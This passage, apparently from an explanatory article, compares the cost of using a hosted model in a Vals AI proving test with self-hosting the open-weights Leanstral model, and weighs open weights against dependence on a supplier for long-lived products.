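In the Vals AI test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved every problem at an average cost of $0.56, so the same money would pay for more than 15,000 problems. A team that ran the server only one working day a week would pay about $420 a month, enough for about 740 problems. Leanstral becomes competitive when a team already has the hardware or has enough work to keep the server busy day and night.

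The best argument for open weights is that they reduce dependence on a supplier, who can raise prices, change terms or retire a model in the middle of a long project. The risk is small for finished proofs, since they remain valid and the team can continue with another company's model. It is larger for a product that includes the prover, such as a programming tool that must behave the same way for years or work without an internet connection. A company building such a product may reasonably prefer a weaker model that it can keep.

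Even then, Leanstral isn't the only choice, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model that did well in the Vals AI test, also has open weights. The earlier Kimi-K2.5 had about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as Leanstral, and a model of that size needs a much larger server. Downloading Leanstral therefore makes the most sense for a team that has to keep its code in-house and has only a few graphics processors.
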